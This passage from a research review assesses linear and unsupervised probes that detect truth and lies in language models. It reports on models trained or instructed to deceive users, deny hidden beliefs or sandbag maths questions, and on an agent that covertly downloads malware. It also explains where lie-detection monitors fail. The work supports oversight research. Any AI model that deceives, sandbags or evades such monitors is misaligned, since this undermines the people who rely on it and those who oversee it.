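Logistic regression and CCS had the same contrast pairs on Alice's easy questions, but CCS and the top principal component separated even Alice's own answers less well. Their AUROC on Bob's hard questions closely followed their AUROC on Alice's easy ones, and they rarely switched to predicting the model's output. Supervised probes transferred less predictably, but with a well-chosen layer they reached a higher AUROC on Bob's hard questions.

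CCS and the principal component need no labels, so they can be trained on all the prompts, but doing so made both much worse. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that finds either one does well. In Bob's prompts the two can differ, and nothing in an unsupervised probe's training determines which one it finds. Mallen and colleagues conclude that neither method benefits directly from being unsupervised.

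The 54% figure therefore also depends on a kind of supervision. Someone has to pick out prompts where the model answers truthfully, which requires knowing the correct answers. Those answers could serve as labels for training a supervised probe.

The ranking depends on the prompt format. Mixing at least ten phrasings reduced the share of the gap that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs only fell from 87% to 83%. Mallen and colleagues then put the varied texts into a frame that always ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" With this frame, the top principal component recovered 67% when trained on all prompts, slightly more than the 65% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that a direct question about truth can make the right answer salient enough to find without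 trusted examples.

### Why middle layers did better

The labels on Alice's prompts match both the right answer and what the model is about to say, so a supervised probe could learn either. Which one it learned depended on the layer. There was little to learn in the early layers. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers usually still predicted the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's errors. Plausibly, the model works out the answer first and then adapts it to the name. Activations near the final layer have to determine the next token, so they strongly encode the upcoming output.

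Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing the layer. They take the earliest layer whose AUROC on familiar questions exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the first layer with at least 0.88. The rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts. But they proposed it after seeing that probes on middle layers carried over better, so it was partly bound to succeed on the same models.

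### Perfect aliasing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game with a secret bit to show how badly a late-layer probe can go wrong. The system prompt gives the model the bit, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the prompt changes which letters stand for 0 and 1 each time.

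| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we train a probe only on the ally trials, where the model complies with the demand for truth. The secret bit and the prescribed answer always match on these trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe for either one uses the same activations and labels and produces the same weights, so we can't tell from accuracy on ally trials whether the probe tracks the bit or the prescribed answer.

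On rival trials, the two descriptions make opposite predictions. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with bit 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial with bit 0. As a detector of the bit, the probe has the AUROC

A = P(s₁ > s₀)

with ties counting one half. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. As a detector of the prescribed answer, the same probe therefore has the AUROC

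P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − A

The labels alone guarantee that the two AUROCs sum to one, whatever the model. "The truth probe scores 0.1" and "the prescribed-answer probe scores 0.9" therefore describe the same measurement, although only the first sounds as if the model had hidden something.

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for deceiving rivals and only instructed others to. The table gives AUROCs for the secret bit on rival trials at the final layer.

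| Model | How it came to deceive | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewarded, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | rewarded, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

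In the last two rows, the model learned to give every rival the same bit, which is false about half of the time, yet the ally-trained probe still tracked the truth fairly well. Aliasing therefore doesn't determine what the probe will do on rival trials, which depends on other properties of the model, including layer depth. In the inverting models for which Jayabahu plots every layer, the ally-trained probe also reached 1.000 at some earlier layer and inverted only later, which fits what Mallen and colleagues found.

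Training on both kinds of trial separates the two labels, and the resulting probes are perfect. But they were also trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A more serious problem is that the training required rival trials with correct labels, which someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have.

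Retraining a probe for each condition can also make a model appear to hide a bit that a fixed probe still detects. Jayabahu gave one instructed Llama model 14 system prompts without changing its weights. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe trained on a separate reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 prompts. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly.

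The prompt in this game states what is true, which makes the truth easy to establish but means that a probe may be decoding a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of trial then stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and rose to 1.000 in later layers, so it was no longer just reading a copied token. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version.

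Even when a probe reads the bit perfectly, the model may not use it. When Jayabahu pushed the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model along the truth direction from the mixed trials, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became truthful. In the instructed version, the direction from ally trials changed the answers more than the direction from mixed trials did, even though it was the worse truth probe.

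### Scores below chance outside the game

The usual training data for lie detectors pair each factual statement with two system prompts, one calling for honesty and one for deception. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested such a probe on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. It had an AUROC of 0.374 on known facts from the MASK benchmark, which uses prompts to pressure the model to lie and a separate question to establish what the model takes to be true.

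Supervised probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten. As with Bob's prompts, a probe trained with the right labels could nearly always find the information. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. Aliasing could explain a score below chance, because "the prompt asked for deception" and "the model is lying" coincide in the training data, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that it explains this one.

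### Models with verified beliefs

A secret bit in a prompt establishes what the model has been told, but most interesting lies are about things that don't appear in the conversation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement: the context clearly supports it, the model reliably asserts it when it isn't pressured to say otherwise, or the model couldn't have mastered its training without learning it.

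A model trained to say "the sky is green" may be lying, but it may also have come to believe it, or have learned the words as a reflex. Cooney examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they denied. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

Cooney therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind acts as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English and denies doing so. Cooney kept only replies whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

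Such reasoning was part of the training data, so the models might have learned to write it without it reflecting anything deeper. Cooney therefore also gave them new tasks in which the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned. For example, a sentence about going to the bakery has to take feminine endings in French if a woman is speaking. The older Qwen gender models acted on their assigned belief in 60% of cases and the newer ones in 78%, while the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The other four of the seven kinds of model were checked only on their written reasoning.

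The table gives median results for these models trained to lie and for ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
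| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Cooney set it so that each detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and this threshold was badly placed for the trained models. The first probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC is 0.75, so its scores still contain information. They are of limited use to a monitor without a known way to choose a better threshold.

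The fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the "did you lie?" probe's loss of accuracy. When Cooney used a prompt to produce the same denials about gender, this probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompt, so the style of lying was already a problem for them.

Cooney's check is also partly circular, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some way. It favours detectors that read the written reasoning, and a language model judging that reasoning scored 0.82. We don't know how probes would do on a model that never writes its belief down.

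Later work on the same models shows that the activations contained information that these detectors missed. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the model either contradicted or respected something established in the context. Their largest probe, a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and layers, reached a median AUROC of 0.94 on Cooney's models, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. In one test, two models denied the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one had it. The large probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

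This shows that fine-tuning had not erased the difference between lying and honesty. It doesn't show that a linear probe would work, since the new detector differs in both its training data and its form. Like any powerful probe, the detector may also have computed part of the answer itself.

### Whose belief does the probe report?

Role-play makes it harder to say what a model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times without a special role and dropped any question where the assistant's answers disagreed with the facts. They then had three models play 15 characters who reject those facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses, half from the assistant and half from the characters.

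By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. They choose this definition for safety, because users see the same false claim whatever the reason for it, but they don't call such replies clear cases of deception. The five answers show what the assistant says by default, but they can't show that this belief persists while the model plays someone else.

Von Klinski and colleagues evaluated eight earlier probes, along with a version of one of them adapted to conversations. At first most did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the false replies all came from prompts that assigned a character and the true ones from prompts that didn't, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the same character prompt. In each of three further tests, they made truth conflict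 with one other property: how likely the text is, what the character privately believes, or whether the reply follows instructions. The last test uses a prompt that requests the answer to a sum in square brackets, and compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
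|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.96 only because its direction was reversed almost everywhere; it scored 0.00 on the character's belief. In ordinary training data, a true answer is also the answer the model should give, and the probes had learned to detect whether an answer was the one the model should give at least as much as whether it was true.

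The new probe is another logistic regression. Its training data include plain and negated statements, like those of the probe in the first row, but also questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. On those questions the true answer differs from the obedient one, much as rival trials separate the secret bit from the prescribed answer, so the perfect scores in the last three columns are unsurprising. The 0.98 under the same character prompt is more impressive, because no such characters appeared in training. These three properties can't fully explain that score, since on Gemma 4 31B the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three tests and still scored 0.17 when both replies followed the same character prompt.

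Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model's default beliefs survive role-play by training it to answer as historical figures. They scaled probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on answers in character, false claims that the figure would have believed scored only 0.05 higher. A more thorough method, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised their scores by 0.12. Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

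These scores alone can't show that the model keeps its own view, because Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain true and false statements, and a similar probe scored only 0.07 on von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test. Their behavioural test provides separate evidence. When challenged about a false claim in character, the model defended it 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, which is consistent with the small shift in the probe. After the more thorough training, it did so 62% of the time, more often than the malicious models (56%), although the probe had moved less than half as far. The thoroughly trained model had therefore largely adopted the character's belief as measured by the behavioural test, but hardly at all as measured by the probe.

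### A lie and an honest reply in the same words

Some lies have the same wording as honest answers. In one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of model lies, a user who has stated a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model sometimes denies knowing the answer, even though it gives that answer when there is no pressure to conceal it. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found 78 such lies by Llama 3.3 70B that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They also found 112 honest replies with the same wording.

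Across that whole part of the benchmark, checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.92, without using any activations. A good overall score could therefore come from learning only the wording. Al Zami and colleagues built directions from the difference between deceptive and honest characters that the model had played. On the identical sentences, their three main directions did no better than random ones for Llama and Qwen, and only one of the three clearly beat random directions on any of the four models.

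They then tried a direction for knowledge, using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after each question. The difference between the two sets' average activations separated lies from identical honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This difference-in-means probe needs labels for what the model knows, which people can check, but no examples of lying.

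The identical wording doesn't rule out every alternative explanation, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. The two sets of training questions differ enough in subject and form that a classifier given only their text can tell them apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions lowered this to 86%, and the direction built from it still passed all the tests that Al Zami and colleagues had fixed in advance. There is also some uncertainty about the lies themselves, because Cooney reports wrong labels in the part of the benchmark that uses harmful requests.

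### Lies that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, researchers told the model to lie or trained it to. Unprompted lies are rarer, so an average score can hide a detector's failure to catch them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama models to flag deceptive replies. The AUROC over all replies was 0.94 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 for the one with 70 billion. But the detectors flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies the models told unprompted.

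The two results are compatible because unprompted lies made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. The overall AUROC is an average over all the lies, so each kind counts in proportion to its number. Suppose the larger model's detector ranked every prompted lie above every honest reply and placed the unprompted lies at random. Its AUROC would be

0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.979

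which rounds to the reported 0.98. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 0.95. The overall figures thus contain almost no information about unprompted lies, which are the ones a monitor would need to catch.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues describe the missed lies as subtle and don't consider them strong evidence that the detector is broken. Possible labeling errors give this view some support. In their main dataset, the system prompt states the relevant facts, so a reply is false by the model's own context if it contradicts them, but a language model has to judge which replies do. Its mistakes would distort rare categories most. If it wrongly labeled 2% of 3,000 honest replies as deceptive, there would be 60 apparent lies that a detector of real lies shouldn't flag. Even so, such errors would have to account for nearly all 122 cases to explain why a detector caught only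 two or three.

The failure also fits a wider pattern among probes trained on requested lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural-network probes on four language models' replies to prompts that asked for either truth or deception. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise got the question right. With all the available data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of this kind and 0.67 on kinds they had not seen, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data kept raising the first figure but began to lower the second. Goyal and colleagues suspect that more examples made the probes better at recognising traces of the instruction to lie, which unprompted lies don't have.

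## Easy labelled examples as the practical baseline

Most of the cases for which researchers want a truth probe, such as unprompted lies, are hard to collect and label. A supervised ceiling requires correct labels for the task itself, so it is available only where there is less need for an unsupervised probe. But people can nearly always label something easier. The practical alternative to an unsupervised probe is therefore a supervised probe trained on easy statements and applied to the hard task, an approach known as easy-to-hard generalization.

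### Two comparisons with different purposes

Suppose that on some benchmark a random probe has an AUROC of 0.60, CCS 0.75, a probe trained on easy labels 0.80, and a probe trained on the benchmark's own labels 0.90. CCS improves on the random probe by 0.15, which is half the improvement from training on the benchmark's own labels. It also scores 0.05 less than the easy-label probe, so training on easy labels would have been the better choice. If the easy-label probe had reached only 0.65, CCS would have been the better choice, although it would still have scored 0.15 less than the probe trained on the benchmark's own labels.

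Comparing an unsupervised probe with the ceiling measures how much it missed, while comparing it with an easy-label probe tests whether doing without labels was worthwhile. The training labels also determine the easy-label probe's sign, meaning which side is true. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign and the layer in ways that help CCS, so an easy-label probe that ties with CCS in their experiments would probably do better than CCS in practice.

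In these experiments, a method may use a base model, unlabelled examples of the hard task and labelled examples of an easy one. The easy examples are Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. Adding more of their datasets made little difference in preliminary tests. A probe can't solve the comparisons here by subtracting one number from the other, because both texts in a contrast pair contain the same numbers, which cancel in the difference between the two texts.

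Canavan and colleagues also test methods that prompt the model and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. One of them, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as worked examples in the next. They vary the data in three ways:

| Difficulty | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more salient than truth | Maths solutions, political statements, comments on news sites | Llama 3.1 8B |
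| Unbalanced training data | Maths solutions | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Unbalanced training data | Sequences of computer commands | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Questions without a correct answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Llama 3.1 70B |

### When something else is more salient than truth

Each maths prompt shows two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and claims that the first is more correct. Canavan and colleagues added an extra feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt said that a professor had reached that solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation, and within 2 points with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features, which would fit the results with "Banana"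 and "Shed". Cluster normalization, which had helped against random words, made no appreciable difference to CCS or the top principal component here.

The other two datasets needed no added feature. One consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and whether a statement is correct is unrelated to whether it is left-wing. When the prompt was about political stance, every method's answers matched stance better than correctness. When it was about correctness, the answers from every method except ensembles of principal components still matched stance better. The other dataset consists of comments from news sites. When the prompt was about sexual content, the answers usually matched toxicity at least as well as sexual content, and only bootstrapping avoided this.

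The easy-label probe failed on both datasets, even though its training labels had nothing to do with politics or toxicity. This can happen because easy labels exclude only the distractions that vary in the easy data. Suppose, for illustration, that truth changes the pair difference by 1 or −1 along one direction, and political stance changes it by 10 or −10 along another. Training on number comparisons gives truth a weight of 1, but it also leaves a weight of 0.2 on stance because the two directions aren't quite at right angles. Number comparisons don't vary in political stance, so training doesn't correct this. On political statements, truth then contributes 1 or −1 to the score and stance contributes 2 or −2, so the probe classifies every statement by its politics.

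### Mostly safe commands

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. CCS should struggle with such data, because if every question has the same answer, subtracting the means removes the truth signal along with the effect of the final word. On the maths problems, CCS and the top principal component did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, as expected, but at least about as well with only incorrect solutions. One possible reason is that incorrect solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the subtraction.

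The commands come from a more realistic setting, in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, carried out system administration tasks either honestly or while trying to download and run a dummy malware file. Canavan and colleagues kept 3,438 sequences of ten commands, about two thirds of them safe, and put different tasks in the training and test sets. They set the share of safe sequences in the training set to 50%, 99% or 100%.

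When 99% or 100% of sequences were safe, only the easy-label probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of safe sequences can't affect this probe, because it never trains on commands. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. CCS could therefore be the better choice for the smaller model, but only with a balanced training set, and balancing one requires labels. Two models and one task are too few to tell whether easy labels generally work better in larger models.

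Most methods did poorly even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a post about the same experiments, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that detects length does not distinguish them.

The data also contain a possible shortcut. The original experiment sometimes replaced suspicious commands with commands from a weaker model. At least one such command appears in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would rank those 58% correctly and the remaining safe sequences at random, for an AUROC of

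0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79

The easy-label probe's score of 0.87 is higher than this, and training on number comparisons should not teach it to detect the weaker model's style. Still, some of its score could come from the difference in style if the weaker model's commands happen to look more innocent.

### Questions without an answer

A probe should be unsure when a question has no correct answer or the model can't answer it. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to opinions. They measured relative confidence, the share of the total variance that comes from variation among the maths scores:

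½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores and μ for their means. The result is 1 if all the opinion scores equal the maths mean, and 0.5 if both sets have the same distribution. It is much lower if a probe mostly separates maths from politics. For example, it is 0.05 if the means are 3 and −3 and each set has a variance of 1.

No unsupervised or easy-label method reached 0.6, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two means are equal, a value below 0.6 implies that the political scores have a standard deviation at least 82% as large as the maths scores. CCS separated the examples by dataset, a yes-or-no property that satisfies its loss. Bootstrapping worked well on the solutions but ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

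This overconfidence isn't surprising given how the probes are trained. For an opinion, both texts should get a probability of 0.5, but the confidence loss in CCS penalises that answer. The easy-label probe is trained only on number comparisons, which all have a definite answer. The supervised reference has an advantage because it is trained with a target of 0.5 for every opinion. Canavan and colleagues used it as their example of good performance on this task, but they acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the two kinds of question were so different that they were easy to separate by dataset.

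### Combining the two kinds of training

Easy labels might help choose among the features that an unsupervised method finds. Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and the supervised loss on the easy ones. The second takes up to 256 principal components or random probes and gives more weight to those that do well on the easy examples. Each weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a component with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy data gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But if the other 255 components are all at 0.5, together they still have 82% of the total weight.

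They also tried ensembles that need no easy labels. These add one probe at a time, reversing its predictions if they differ from the current ensemble's on most examples. This helps if the probes make different mistakes, but if most of them track the professor's opinion, the consensus will too.

Some of these methods did better than CCS or the easy-label probe on particular datasets. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity one. Rescaling all the probes in an ensemble to the same variance, so that the most variable ones couldn't dominate, made the results worse on the maths problems with the professor. No method did well on all three difficulties. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in use, where there would be no correct labels to reveal them.

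### A method that matched correct labels

Canavan and colleagues tested no methods that fine-tune the model, and the best results for unsupervised methods come from fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, internal coherence maximization (ICM) chooses labels for a whole dataset by maximising

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ for an example xᵢ from the other examples and their labels. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking as correct two different answers to the same maths problem. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label could score well. The constant α sets the balance between the terms.

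The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labelled examples or include them in its prompt. The table compares the percentage accuracy of models that learned from these labels with that of models that learned from externally supplied labels.

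| Task | Externally supplied labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 78.1 (correct labels) | 77.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (correct labels) | 90.9 |
| Comparing replies (Alpaca) | 65.5 (one human label each) | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 (correct labels) | 79.7 |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the gender task, so ICM elicited an ability beyond theirs. Models also learned more from ICM labels than from equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to correct ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to how the model itself understands the task.

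But ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. In a larger experiment, they trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge replies. Human labels gave better results on average when each method had 5,000 pairs of replies, although ICM with 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 6%.

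The labelled reference here differs from the ceiling in the probing studies. Fine-tuning changes the model, and worked examples change its activations, whereas a probe reads an unchanged model's activations for a fixed prompt. The results therefore don't show that ICM recovers nearly everything a linear probe could decode. They also provide no evidence about easy labels, because the correct labels come from the target task.

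### Simpler methods and larger training sets

Some of the apparent success may reflect a low starting point. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods on the same datasets. The table shows how much of the gap these methods closed between the untrained model's accuracy and its accuracy with correct labels.

| Labels | In the prompt | Iterative fine-tuning |
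|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapped labels without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

For fine-tuning, the first row uses labels that the model predicted after seeing randomly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so these examples must help by showing the model what the task is and how to answer. A gap measured from the model's answers without examples therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with the task. The prompts in the original experiments also ended in an unnecessary space, which made the models' answers slightly worse. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a starting accuracy of about 75%, up from 65% in the original study, and an accuracy of about 78% with correct labels. This reduced the gap from 15 points to 3.

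On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions also leaks information about the correct labels. It requires two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same correct label, so a model that confidently rejects London must also reject Saint Petersburg, whatever it knows about that city. Some of ICM's 28-point lead over CCS on this dataset may come from this leak.

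Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search.

How closely the unsupervised methods matched training on correct labels also depended on the size of the training set, which was about 2,000 examples in the original study. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points, whereas the simple unsupervised methods usually gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that larger training sets teach the model something new, which unsupervised methods can't do.

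They also compared unsupervised probes with a supervised linear probe as a ceiling, which the original study had not done. Their own unsupervised probe, built on the idea that labels should predict one another, did about as well as CCS, and both were often very close to the supervised probe. The idea adds little to a linear probe because it amounts to pushing the two groups of scores apart, which the confidence loss in CCS already does. But these datasets had no added distractions, so the results are compatible with the failures that Canavan and colleagues found.

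### How far easy labels reach

Easy labels showed promise in the quirky models, where probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered most of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied easy-to-hard generalization more broadly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They measured difficulty by school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and several other properties. They trained on easy or hard questions, tested on hard ones, and computed the gain over zero-shot accuracy from easy training as a fraction of the gain from hard training.

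This share was between 70% and 100% in each of six main comparisons when Llama-2-70b was given worked examples in its prompt. It ranged from 61% to 121% across five comparisons with linear probes trained on 160 questions. A value above 100% means easy questions were better training data than hard ones.

The shares are imprecise. For school grade, the estimate is 96%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points. For high-school and college science, the estimate is 97%, but the interval widens to plus or minus 59 points because the whole gap is only about 5 points. The table shows how accuracy on college questions depended on the examples in the prompt.

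| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on college questions | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 0% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% |

Much of this gain seems to come from seeing the task format. In a separate test, trivial questions, such as which of four foods is usually yellow, raised accuracy from 48.8% to 52.7%, compared with 53.6% for college questions. Hase and colleagues point out that accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the format can't explain the whole gain. But if trivial questions recover about 80% of the gap, recovering a high share of it isn't strong evidence that knowledge of easy facts carries over to hard ones.

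Hase and colleagues' experiments with label errors are more relevant to choosing a probe. They trained linear probes on science questions, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, probes trained on the easy labels were more accurate on hard questions. Easy labels also gave better results more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much to collect. So even when people can label the hard task, a probe trained on those labels may do worse than one trained on easy labels, and would then be a poor ceiling.

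Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had answered each question, using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − β), with the same sigmoid as in logistic regression. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. They divided six datasets into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. Accuracy improved most on levels close to the training level. With larger differences in difficulty the improvement shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. (Some levels are small. One level of GSM8K has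 about 132 questions, so a single accuracy has a standard error of up to about 4 points.)

These results don't directly contradict Hase and colleagues', because how hard a question is for people is only weakly related to how hard it is for models. On most datasets, Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between their difficulty scores and measures such as school grade. The two studies therefore apply to different situations. If people can't label a question but the model represents the answer, Hase and colleagues' results are more relevant. If the model can't work out the answer either, a probe can't extract it, whether it is trained with easy labels or without labels.

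Kordi and colleagues also changed all of a model's weights, which can damage abilities it already had. Training a linear probe leaves the weights unchanged, so the drops below the original accuracy needn't occur with probes. Hase and colleagues could test only on questions whose answers people know. They caution that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, which people can't reliably label however much effort they put in.
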